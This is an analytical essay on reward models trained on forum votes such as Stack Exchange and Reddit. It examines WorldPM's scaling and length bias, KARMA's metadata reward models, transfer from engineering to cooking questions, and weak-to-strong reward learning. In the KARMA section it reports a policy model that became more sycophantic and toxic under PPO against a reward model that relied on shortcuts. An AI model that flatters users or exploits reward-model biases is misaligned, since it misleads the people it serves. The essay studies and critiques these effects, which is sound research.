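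The subjective results are discouraging for reward models that judge advice. Whether the judges were visitors to Chatbot Arena, HelpSteer2's trained raters or GPT-4, the loss soon leveled off or even rose, and the 72-billion-parameter model did no better than the 7-billion one.

The loss can rise even if the scorer's choices don't get worse, because it also depends on the size of the score differences, which can grow during training. Suppose a scorer picks the preferred answer in 63% of pairs. If the two scores in each pair always differ by 0.5, its average loss is 0.66. If they always differ by 2, it makes the same choices but its loss is 0.87, because it is more confident when it is wrong. This overconfidence could explain a rise in loss, but not the absence of any improvement.

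Some of the Chatbot Arena labels are wrong, but they could still be predicted more accurately than the Stack Exchange scorer predicted them. In one example, a user asked for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The user preferred a reply that claimed to prove it, while the vote-trained scorer preferred one with a correct counterexample (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 doesn't divide 13). Despite such errors, Athene-70B, an open reward model, agreed with 66.4% of the Chatbot Arena choices, compared with 63.1% for a Stack Exchange scorer with 7 billion parameters. There was therefore more to learn about these users' preferences, but the scorer didn't learn it from additional Stack Exchange votes.

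After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's training loss dropped suddenly. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had learned a more general representation of preferences. The drop is hard to interpret because it happened in one run and they don't describe a matching jump on the outside tests.

### How the scorer outgrew length

Wang and colleagues think that style explains the flat results. In their account, a scorer trained on more votes gives less weight to style, but the people and models that labeled the subjective tests still reward it, so this improvement lowers the scorer's score.

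The claim about the scorer is well supported. The WorldPM paper reports accuracy separately for held-out Stack Exchange pairs in which the longer answer was preferred and those in which the shorter one was. Very early in training, the scorer was right on 82% of the pairs the longer answer had won and only 57% of those the shorter one had won. A scorer that ignored length would get similar results on both, unless one kind of pair happened to be harder. The scorer had first learned to favor longer answers. With more training, its accuracy stayed about level on pairs the longer answer had won and kept rising on the others.

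WorldPM also measured how closely the scorer's choices followed length, using the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables, here whether an answer is longer and whether it is preferred. If each answer is equally likely to come first, phi is 0.2 when the longer answer wins 60% of the time and 0.4 when it wins 70%. The scorer's choices followed length more closely than the voters' choices did, though the difference tended to shrink with more data and larger models. Lists, headings and bold type showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

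A scorer can exaggerate a bias that it learned from voters. Suppose that longer answers win 60% of the time and that a weak scorer has learned only this pattern. Its best prediction is then the longer answer in every pair, although voters chose it in only 60% of them. A scorer must learn about the content to do better. Small scorers trained on little data should therefore have the strongest length bias. AdvisorQA's PL(5) has 1.4 billion parameters, slightly fewer than the smallest model here, and was trained on a tiny fraction as much data. Length also predicts the votes in the Stanford dataset, so PL(5) may well have learned the same shortcut from its own forum.

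### Separating style from content

To find out how much style affects the subjective tests, the team counted four features of each answer: its length in tokens and its numbers of lists, headings and bold passages. For each feature they calculated

style difference = (amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

An answer of 300 tokens against one of 100 gives 200/400, or 0.5. After putting the four differences on a common scale, they combined them with the scorer's own verdict:

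R = α × (score of A − score of B) + β₁ × (difference in length) + β₂ × (difference in lists) + β₃ × (difference in headings) + β₄ × (difference in bold)

The Bradley-Terry formula then turns R into the probability that people prefer A. A regression finds the weights α and β that best predict the labels in the test set. The regression fits the style preferences in those labels for every scorer, so differences between scorers reflect only what each adds to the prediction beyond style. For comparison, the team ran the regression again with all the β weights set to zero.

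Suppose that A is much longer than B, but the scorer rates A half a point lower for padding. With α at 1 and no correction, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 0.38. If the test's raters like long answers, the regression might give length a weight of 2. Then R is −0.5 + 2 × 0.5, or 0.5, and the probability rises to 0.62. The correction therefore reduces the scorer's penalty for marking down padding on a test whose raters favor it.

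Correcting for style changed the results considerably for Chatbot Arena and GPT-4's labels. The effect grew with model size and training data, as one would expect if the reward models were moving away from the judges' taste in style. With the correction, the 72-billion-parameter model also did better than the 7-billion one on these tests, except on GPT-4's labels, where it remained slightly behind.

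A separate experiment supports this. The vote-trained scorers picked the best of 256 replies from a chatbot, and a model judge then rated the winners. On the Arena Hard benchmark, where the judge is instructed to value concise answers, results kept improving until the scorer had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the instructions don't mention concision, the largest scorer did best after only 600,000 pairs. The chosen replies became shorter throughout training. The two benchmarks also use different questions, and Arena Hard's judge writes its own answer before judging, so concision may not account for all of the difference.

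### Does style explain the flat results?

Style explains some of the findings, but not the main one, which is that more votes didn't improve agreement with the subjective judges even after correcting for it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this remains an open question. Overconfidence probably doesn't explain it either, because the regression also rescales the scores through α, which should remove most of the effect.

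HelpSteer2 is the clearest counterexample. Its trained raters followed guidelines, and correcting for style barely changed the results on their labels. If style had been masking the scorer's improvement elsewhere, that improvement should have been visible here without any correction, but the results were as flat as the others.

*WorldPM-72B*, Qwen's page for the published model, offers a broader explanation. A subjective judgment averages many qualities, and the scorer may improve on some while getting worse on others, leaving the total unchanged. This could be true, but it would fit almost any flat result. HelpSteer2 allows a partial check because its raters scored several qualities separately. As the explanation predicts, the vote-trained scorers became worse at predicting which answer the raters had found more verbose or complex. But the ratings for helpfulness, correctness and coherence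 moved together, with no sign of a gain there to offset the loss.

The correction covers length and formatting but not warmth, humor or confidence, which Stack Exchange voters and people who chat with a language model might value differently. It can also remove too much. Some answers are longer because they contain more help, and the regression counts part of that help as style.

A simpler explanation is that the voters and the judges want partly different things. Stack Exchange users vote for correct and complete solutions to technical problems. A scorer would learn the preferences they share with other people within the first few million pairs, which fits the team's finding that agreement with the subjective judges stopped improving at around 3 million. After that, it would mostly get better at predicting Stack Exchange votes, which helps it detect wrong answers in mathematics but not judge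 matters of taste. If this is right, training on votes from a forum whose members' preferences are closer to the judges' should raise the level at which agreement stops improving. The team could have tested this by running the same experiment on Quora or Reddit, but they scaled up only Stack Exchange.

### Fine-tuning after the votes

The case for using WorldPM as a starting point for fine-tuning is stronger. The team fine-tuned the 72-billion-parameter model on three existing preference datasets, and did the same with a model of equal size that had not been trained on the votes. The table shows style-corrected accuracy in percent, first without and then with training on the votes.

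| Test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs) | RLHFlow (800,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena choices | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |
| Helpfulness (RMB) | 77.8 → 78.5 | 79.8 → 81.7 | 79.3 → 80.9 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Flawed answers (OffsetBias) | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Harmlessness (RMB) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 69.6 → 68.4 | 60.5 → 60.0 |

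Votes helped most with mathematics and with the smallest dataset. They added a modest 1 to 2 points on the subjective tests, where more votes alone had stopped helping. They made little difference on harmlessness. Wang and colleagues describe some of their gains as above 5%, but those percentages are relative, so a rise of about 7 points, from 69.9 to 77.2, counts as 10%.

The number of direct comparisons mattered more than forum votes for predicting human choices. Switching from HelpSteer2 to RLHFlow, without any votes, raised accuracy on Chatbot Arena by 3.4 points, while adding 15 million vote pairs to HelpSteer2 raised it by 1.9 points. The datasets differ in more than size, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that forum votes don't replace direct comparisons. Wang and colleagues similarly write that subjective areas need better annotation and methods more than they need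 more pretraining data.

On one test, the chat part of RewardBench, the scorers that started from votes usually lost a fraction of a point. All of them still scored above 96%, and Stanford AIMS's *RewardBench* page now classes the benchmark as saturated, so the loss matters little.

The team also used WorldPM to train a policy model. They fine-tuned two reward models on private preference data, one of them starting from WorldPM, and used each to train a 32-billion-parameter model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Starting from WorldPM raised results on the company's own tests by 7.9 points for code and 4.6 for creative writing, but by only 1.1 for open-ended questions, the category that sounds closest to advice. These tests follow the Arena Hard method, so a model with a stated preference for concise answers probably judged the responses.

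### Technical votes and personal advice

None of WorldPM's tests covers personal advice, so its relevance there has to be inferred. Votes from the forum that transferred best, which is mostly technical, stopped helping on the tests that resemble advice. Votes from Reddit, where most of the advice is, agreed least with people's choices. A developer might reasonably expect technical votes to help a scorer reject advice that is off topic, incomplete or factually wrong. They seem less likely to help it choose between two sound replies to a personal question, such as how to deal with a friend who tells long stories.

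Some of the training data is advice, though. Wang and colleagues reproduce a Stack Exchange thread in which a beginner in web development, who already knows that a portfolio would help, asks where to find freelance work. The preferred answer, with 11 votes, warns that a beginner who learns only to build the part of a website that users see may have trouble finding work, and recommends learning at least a little server-side code and starting with small jobs. The other answer, with 8 votes, explains how to build a portfolio by making pages for family friends and volunteer groups. Neither says where to find work. The preferred answer is longer and more authoritative, but the other is easier to act on quickly, and it isn't obvious that raters would agree with the voters.

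Qwen recommends fine-tuning the model for each task, and AdvisorQA is a natural candidate for advice. It has about as many training threads as HelpSteer2 has pairs, the size at which the votes helped most. To test whether the Stack Exchange stage helps, one could fine-tune two copies of the same language model on AdvisorQA, one with that stage and one without, and compare them on new LifeProTips threads and on fresh raters' choices between machine-written answers. If Askell and colleagues are right about unlearning, the Stack Exchange stage might even worsen results on the LifeProTips threads.

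Qwen's usage example scores two replies to a request for tips on sleeping better. One gives three numbered suggestions: keep regular hours, avoid screens before bed, and keep the room cool and dark. The other is a careless, unpunctuated line that suggests going to bed earlier, taking some pills or watching television until tired. The first scores 0.63 and the second −1.64, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 91% chance that people prefer the first. Almost anyone would agree, but the better reply is also longer and tidier, so a model could produce the same ranking from length and formatting alone. A harder test would present the second reply's advice as three numbered tips and the first reply's advice in one careless line.

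## KARMA and two related tests: does accuracy on the forum carry over?

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) reports a case where choosing the reward model that better predicts new votes, as developers normally would, seems to have been a mistake. Two reward models were trained on the same Reddit votes. One received only the text of each comment, and the other also received the forum's name and the time of posting. The second predicted votes better, but one of the policy models trained on its scores became more toxic and more inclined to agree with users.

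### Labeling a comment by its parent's score

KARMA is about getting language models to "read the room", for example by recognizing when a joke is welcome, and not about advice in particular. Scott and Roberts expected Reddit votes to reflect this skill. They collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 communities, leaving out explicit and non-English text. Their reward model, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, takes as input a post, the comment being replied to (the parent), some of the other replies, and finally the reply to be scored.

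A reply counts as rewarding if its score is at least 40% of its parent's. The scores below are invented.

| Parent's score | Reply's score | Reply as a share of parent | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 30% | Not rewarding |
| 50 | 20 | 40% | Rewarding |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | Rewarding |

The rule adjusts for the size of the community, but the label still partly measures how little attention the parent comment got. Reddit comments start at a score of 1, so a reply that nobody voted on counts as rewarding whenever its parent has a score of 1 or 2. A reply with 300 votes fails if its parent is a very popular comment.

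One example in the paper is a thread about why people are so uncurious when they carry the world's knowledge in their pockets. The rewarding reply is "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning." Another reply in the thread makes nearly the same point. A neatly phrased reply like this can win approval while doing little to help someone with a problem.

### What AUC measures

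AdvisorQA and the Stanford dataset compare answers within a thread. KARMA labels each comment separately, and its reward model estimates the probability that the comment is rewarding. The text-only version labeled 70.8% of new comments correctly. Scott and Roberts don't report what share of the comments were rewarding, so it isn't clear how much better this is than always guessing the more common label.

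AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids that problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen rewarding comment scores higher than a randomly chosen unrewarding one, so guessing gives 0.5. For example, if three rewarding comments score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two unrewarding ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the rewarding comment scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

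The text-only reward model had an AUC of 0.750. Adding the forum name and posting time raised it to 0.772, or about 22 more correct comparisons per thousand.

Unlike the pairwise accuracy in AdvisorQA, this measure compares comments from different forums, and that makes the forum's name useful by itself. Imagine two forums of equal size, one where 80% of comments are rewarding and one where 20% are. A scorer that reads only the name, and gives every comment from the generous forum the higher score, gets an AUC of 0.80:

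- in 64% of pairs, the rewarding comment is from the generous forum and the other is from the strict one, so the scorer is right
- in 32%, both are from the same forum and tie, which counts as half right
- in 4%, the scorer is wrong

This scorer gives all comments within either forum the same score. In a dataset of pairs from the same thread, both answers come from the same forum, so the forum's name can't favor one of them, although posting time still could.

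### The policy model trained on the better predictor

Scott and Roberts used PPO to train policy models on the reward model's scores. The table shows their results for Falcon-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. Higher is better for humor, and lower is better for toxicity and sycophancy.

| Measure | Before PPO | Text-only reward model | Reward model with forum and time |
|---|---|---|---|
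| Toxicity | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Sycophancy | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Humor recognition | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |

The text-only reward model improved Falcon-1B on all three measures, and the reward model with more information made it worse on all three. Scott and Roberts attribute this to shortcut learning, in which a model does well on familiar data by relying on a surface feature instead of learning the intended skill. Forum names and posting times predict votes on Reddit, so a reward model that has them can predict votes while learning less about the replies. During PPO, though, the policy model controls only the text of its reply, so the reward model's scores have to distinguish good replies from bad ones. Information about which forums vote more generously doesn't help with that.

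This is a reasonable explanation of why the extra accuracy didn't help, but it is less clear why it did harm. If the reward model had only learned less about the text, its scores should have changed Falcon-1B less, but toxicity rose well above its starting level. Perhaps the scores were noisy enough to push Falcon-1B in an arbitrary direction.

How Scott and Roberts applied the reward model could also be responsible. Their text-only comparison used ordinary chat prompts, which have no forum name or posting time. If the comparison with metadata used the same prompts, they had to leave those fields empty or fill them in somehow, and they don't say which. A reward model trained with this metadata might give strange scores without it, even if it had learned a lot about the text.

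Including the forum's name may be useful. If jokes are most common on forums where most replies pass the 40% rule, a text-only reward model will learn to reward joking. A model that also takes the name as input can link the high pass rate to the forum instead. A developer could then score all new replies with the same forum name, so that only the text affects the score. Scott and Roberts could distinguish these explanations by giving every comment in the Reddit test set the same forum name and time. If the AUC then fell well below 0.750, the reward model had learned less from the text.

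The comparison covers only two policy models, and Pythia-1B doesn't show the harm seen in Falcon-1B. Its toxicity and sycophancy were both lowest after training with the metadata version, though all three sycophancy values were close to zero. Its humor recognition was 0.499 with metadata and 0.501 without. Scott and Roberts don't report repeated training runs, so Falcon-1B's result could be due to chance in a single run. *KARMA* shows that a better predictor of votes can produce a worse policy model, but not that it usually does.

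### KARMA's other claims

Scott and Roberts trained six policy models with the text-only reward model, once on ordinary chat prompts and once on Reddit conversations. The table shows toxicity (lower is better) and scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions (closer to zero is better).

| Policy model | Toxicity before | After chat | After Reddit | TruthfulQA before | After chat | After Reddit |
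|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| Llama-8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

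According to the abstract, factuality fell "across all conditions". It fell for all six models after chat training, but rose for all three Pythia models after Reddit training. The rise doesn't necessarily mean that these models became more truthful. The two smallest started with quite different scores and finished with almost exactly the same one, which looks more like model degradation than learning.

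Scott and Roberts conclude that the conflict with factual accuracy is part of the reward itself, since it appeared even when the policy model wasn't trained on Reddit text. They considered whether PPO had made the models forget things, and rejected this because scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, barely fell. That check works for Falcon and Llama but not for the Pythia models, which started at 20% to 25% on four-option questions, no better than guessing. A better control would be to run PPO with a reward model trained without Reddit data. If TruthfulQA scores fell by as much, Reddit votes wouldn't be the cause.

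Similarly, the claim that exposure to Reddit text makes a model more toxic holds for Falcon and Llama but not for Pythia. Reddit training lowered toxicity in every Pythia model, and in the two smallest it did so by more than chat training. It also reduced sycophancy more than chat training did in Falcon-1B and Falcon-7B, although Scott and Roberts worried that Reddit's echo chambers would encourage sycophancy. Falcon-1B's score fell from 0.482 to 0.383 after chat training and to 0.182 after Reddit training.

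The improvements in humor detection are real but tiny. Chat training raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points and Reddit training by 0.1 to 2.9. Gains this small can be statistically significant on a large test, but the best model still reached only 53.5%. Guessing gives 50%, because half of the texts in the benchmark are jokes. Sentiment classification is slightly better evidence, since chat training improved five of the six models, one of them by 5 points, although Reddit training improved only one.

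The reduction in stereotyping depends on an odd scoring rule. The score is positive if a model rates stereotyped sentences as more likely than their counterparts, negative if it does the opposite, and 0 if it has no preference. Scott and Roberts treat lower scores as always better, so they count Pythia-70M's move from −0.19 to −2.07 as a reduction in bias, even though it ended further from 0.

### From engineers to cooks

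*KARMA* compares reward models but does not train one on a particular community and test it on another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) come closer to this in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*. They trained policy models on votes from r/AskEngineers and tested them on questions from r/AskCulinary. Both forums are in the Stanford dataset.

They started from two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, neither previously trained as a chatbot. They trained each model with SFT and then on preferences, using one of five methods, including DPO and PPO. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, then compared each model's answer with the one the forum had preferred. The table shows how often GPT-5-nano chose the Llama model's answer.

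| Training | Engineering questions | Cooking questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6% | 61.4% |
| SFT on engineering | 60.7% | 60.1% |
| SFT and DPO on engineering | 64.0% | 62.0% |
| SFT on both forums, DPO on engineering | 59.4% | 58.8% |
| SFT on cooking, DPO on engineering | 59.3% | 64.7% |
| SFT and DPO on a larger model's cooking answers | 72.8% | 75.5% |

Karouzos and colleagues define the generalization gap as a model's win rate in the domain it was trained on minus its win rate outside that domain. The gap is only 2 points for the model trained entirely on engineering with DPO, so the training seems to have transferred well.

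Training Llama on engineering raised its win rate by 9.4 points on engineering questions but by only 0.6 points on cooking questions, so hardly any of the improvement carried over. The gap between the trained model's win rates on the two topics looks small because the cooking answers were easier to beat, and the untrained model already won more often there.

OLMo's results make it hard to find one rule about transfer that fits both models. Training it on engineering with DPO lowered its win rate by less than a point on both engineering and cooking, so there was no improvement to transfer. SFT alone barely changed its win rate on engineering but raised it by 7 points on cooking.

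One example shows the effect of training on engineering votes. A cook who always roasts turkey on chopped celery, carrots and onions asks whether the vegetables add flavor or stop the dripping fat from burning, and whether string beans would work instead. The forum's preferred answer recommends putting potatoes under the bird, which answers neither question. The answer from the Llama model trained on engineering explains that the vegetables soak up fat, prevent smoke and reduce the risk of fire, and includes a claim to have once had such a fire. Answers from models also trained on cooking answers mention stock, gravy and mirepoix.

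Karouzos and colleagues think the engineering style is out of place and worry that a model judge will miss this. When they told the judge to value a professional culinary manner and mark down technical jargon, models trained only on engineering lost 3 to 4 points. But a judge with those instructions would mark down jargon whether or not cooks mind it. The person asking had brought up smoke, so the engineer's answer is arguably the most responsive one, apart from the invented fire.

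People found these comparisons difficult too. Three volunteers judged 60 pairs from each forum. Excluding ties, any two volunteers agreed on an average of 69% of the engineering pairs and 77% of the cooking pairs. The judge agreed with individual volunteers on 62% to 80%, so it was about as reliable as another volunteer. However, the volunteers weren't required to know anything about cooking or engineering, so the check can't show whether regulars on either forum would agree with these judgments.

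### The method that narrowed the gap

The highest win rates for Llama came from pseudo-labeling, which creates preference pairs for a forum without using its votes. A larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, wrote three answers to each cooking question. Karouzos and colleagues labeled all three as better than the forum's own answer and trained the smaller model on these pairs.

This method replaces the votes with the assumption that the larger model always wins, so it doesn't help the votes transfer. The assumption closely matches the judge, which preferred the larger model's answer in 97.5% of a sample of cooking pairs. It also explains why training on cooking answers raised Llama's win rate on engineering questions to 72.8%, far above the 64.0% from training on engineering votes. The small model probably learned the larger model's general way of answering.

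Training with pseudo-labels also made the outputs less varied. Karouzos and colleagues measured this on a separate task, moving from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles. They had each model write 16 summaries of the same article and scored variety as one minus the average similarity in meaning. DPO on Reddit summaries scored 0.24, and DPO with pseudo-labels scored 0.07. About 10% of the pseudo-labeled model's summaries began with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human ones. A judge that sees one summary at a time can't detect this repetition. Pseudo-labeled advice might have the same problem, but they didn't measure its variety.

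Moving from engineers to cooks was a milder change than moving from Reddit posts to news articles. A Llama model trained on Reddit summaries with SFT and DPO won 85% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 38% on news articles. Engineers and cooks both answer questions on Reddit in a few informal paragraphs, so only the subject and the community changed, while news summaries also required a different kind of writing.

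### Learning from a smaller model's labels

Karouzos and colleagues evaluated the answers that policy models wrote. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests the reward models themselves, although none of its data comes from forum votes. It studies weak-to-strong generalization, in which a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use this setup to imitate a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. It could also apply to a developer who uses a small vote-trained scorer to label machine-written answers, then trains a larger scorer on those labels.

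They split each preference dataset in half. A small model learned from the original labels in one half, then labeled the other half with probabilities, and a larger model learned only from those. For helpfulness they used three datasets:

- HelpSteer3, with preferences from several human annotators per pair
- Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, which the SteamSHP models also learned from
- UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings

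The table gives the pairwise accuracy of reward models trained on HelpSteer3. The small model is a Llama with 1 billion parameters and the large one has 8 billion. For comparison, the last row shows large models trained on the original labels of the dataset each test came from.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 (home) | Anthropic | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, original labels | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
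| Large, small model's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large, small model's labels, with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large, trained on the test's own dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The large model trained on the small model's labels was right on 75.7% of forum comparisons and 54.4% of Anthropic's, a drop of 21.3 points to just above chance. Some of that drop occurs because Anthropic's pairs are harder to predict. Even a large model trained directly on them gets only 72.6%, so a fairer measure of the accuracy lost in the transfer is the 18.2-point gap between 72.6% and 54.4%.

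Le and colleagues divide this loss into two parts:

loss = (trained on the test's dataset − trained elsewhere with original labels) + (trained elsewhere with original labels − trained elsewhere with the small model's labels)

Here the changed dataset accounts for 11.7 points of the loss and the small model's labels for 6.6. Averaged over all the datasets and both model families, the changed dataset accounts for 5.2 points and the labels for 1.2. Better labels would therefore have recovered little of the average loss, and a developer who cleaned up a forum's votes without adding other sources might also recover little.

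### Keeping the model close to where it started

Le and colleagues suspect that training on one dataset makes a model replace generally useful features with ones that suit only that dataset. Their remedy, called ANCHOR, keeps a frozen copy of the language model as it was before training and penalizes differences from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × (drift on answer A + drift on answer B)

Drift is the average squared difference between the two models' last-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens. The constant λ is 0.0001. If the numbers in the hidden states typically differ by 30, each answer's drift is 900. The two answers together have a drift of 1,800, so the penalty is 0.0001 × 1,800, or 0.18. That is large enough to matter, since the preference loss is 0.69 when the model is only guessing.

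ANCHOR raised accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons from 54.4% to 61.2%, which is as good as training on HelpSteer3's original labels. It also raised accuracy on comparisons from the same source as the training data. In a more practical test, reward models trained on HelpSteer3 picked the best of four UltraFeedback replies 45.2% of the time without ANCHOR and 48.9% of the time with it. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

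Simpler measures also helped. Stopping training early raised accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons by about 2 points. Penalizing changes to the model's weights instead of its hidden states did slightly better than ANCHOR on UltraFeedback but worse on Anthropic's comparisons. Of the three values of λ that Le and colleagues tried, the smallest worked best, so an even weaker penalty might work better.

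ANCHOR can't fix every mismatch. With Qwen models trained on HelpSteer3, it lowered accuracy on Anthropic's comparisons from 59.4% to 56.8%. The small Qwen model had also reached 59.4%. The large model trained on the original labels was 3.5 points more accurate than the small one on HelpSteer3, but 1 point less accurate on Anthropic's comparisons. The 1-point difference could be chance, but the large model's advantage on HelpSteer3 clearly didn't carry over. This resembles KARMA's result, except that here there are no forum names or posting times that could explain it.

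The datasets differ in too many ways to show what caused the losses. Preferred replies average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic's data. The prompts, the systems that wrote the replies and the instructions to annotators also differ, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects.

### Changing one thing at a time

A reward model trained on LifeProTips could fail elsewhere because the questions are about something new, because another community values different things in an answer, or because a machine wrote the answers. More varied threads would help with new subjects, votes from the other community would help with different values, and new comparisons by raters would help with machine-written answers. The move from engineers to cooks changed both subject and community. In the WorldPM experiments, where Reddit data transferred weakly, all three changed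 at once.

A more useful test would change one of them at a time:

| Test set | Subject | Community | Author of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New LifeProTips threads on familiar subjects | Same | Same | People |
| LifeProTips threads about sleep, after training without any | New | Same | People |
| Familiar subjects on another advice forum | Same | New | People |
| Machine answers to new LifeProTips questions on familiar subjects | Same | Same | Language models |

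Machine answers have no votes, so a panel of raters should judge a sample from every set, including the human answers that do have votes. Otherwise, a drop in accuracy on machine answers might come from replacing voters with raters. The votes are still needed for the other forum because they record what its members value, and outside raters may not share those values.

Each set also needs its own reference point, such as the accuracy of a scorer trained on similar data. Around 740 pairs per set would give a 5-point margin of error for the difference between two sets at accuracies near 60%. That is more than twice as many comparisons as AdvisorQA's raters made in its main test of the votes, but anyone who can afford to train a policy model could easily afford that many.

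Accuracy on all four sets still wouldn't show how a policy model behaves after training on the scores. Before running PPO, a developer choosing between two scorers could have each one pick the best of several machine answers to the same questions, then ask people which picks they prefer. This takes much less compute than PPO and tests the scorers on the kind of text they will score during training. The developer should keep the scorer that picks better advice, even if it predicts votes less accurately.
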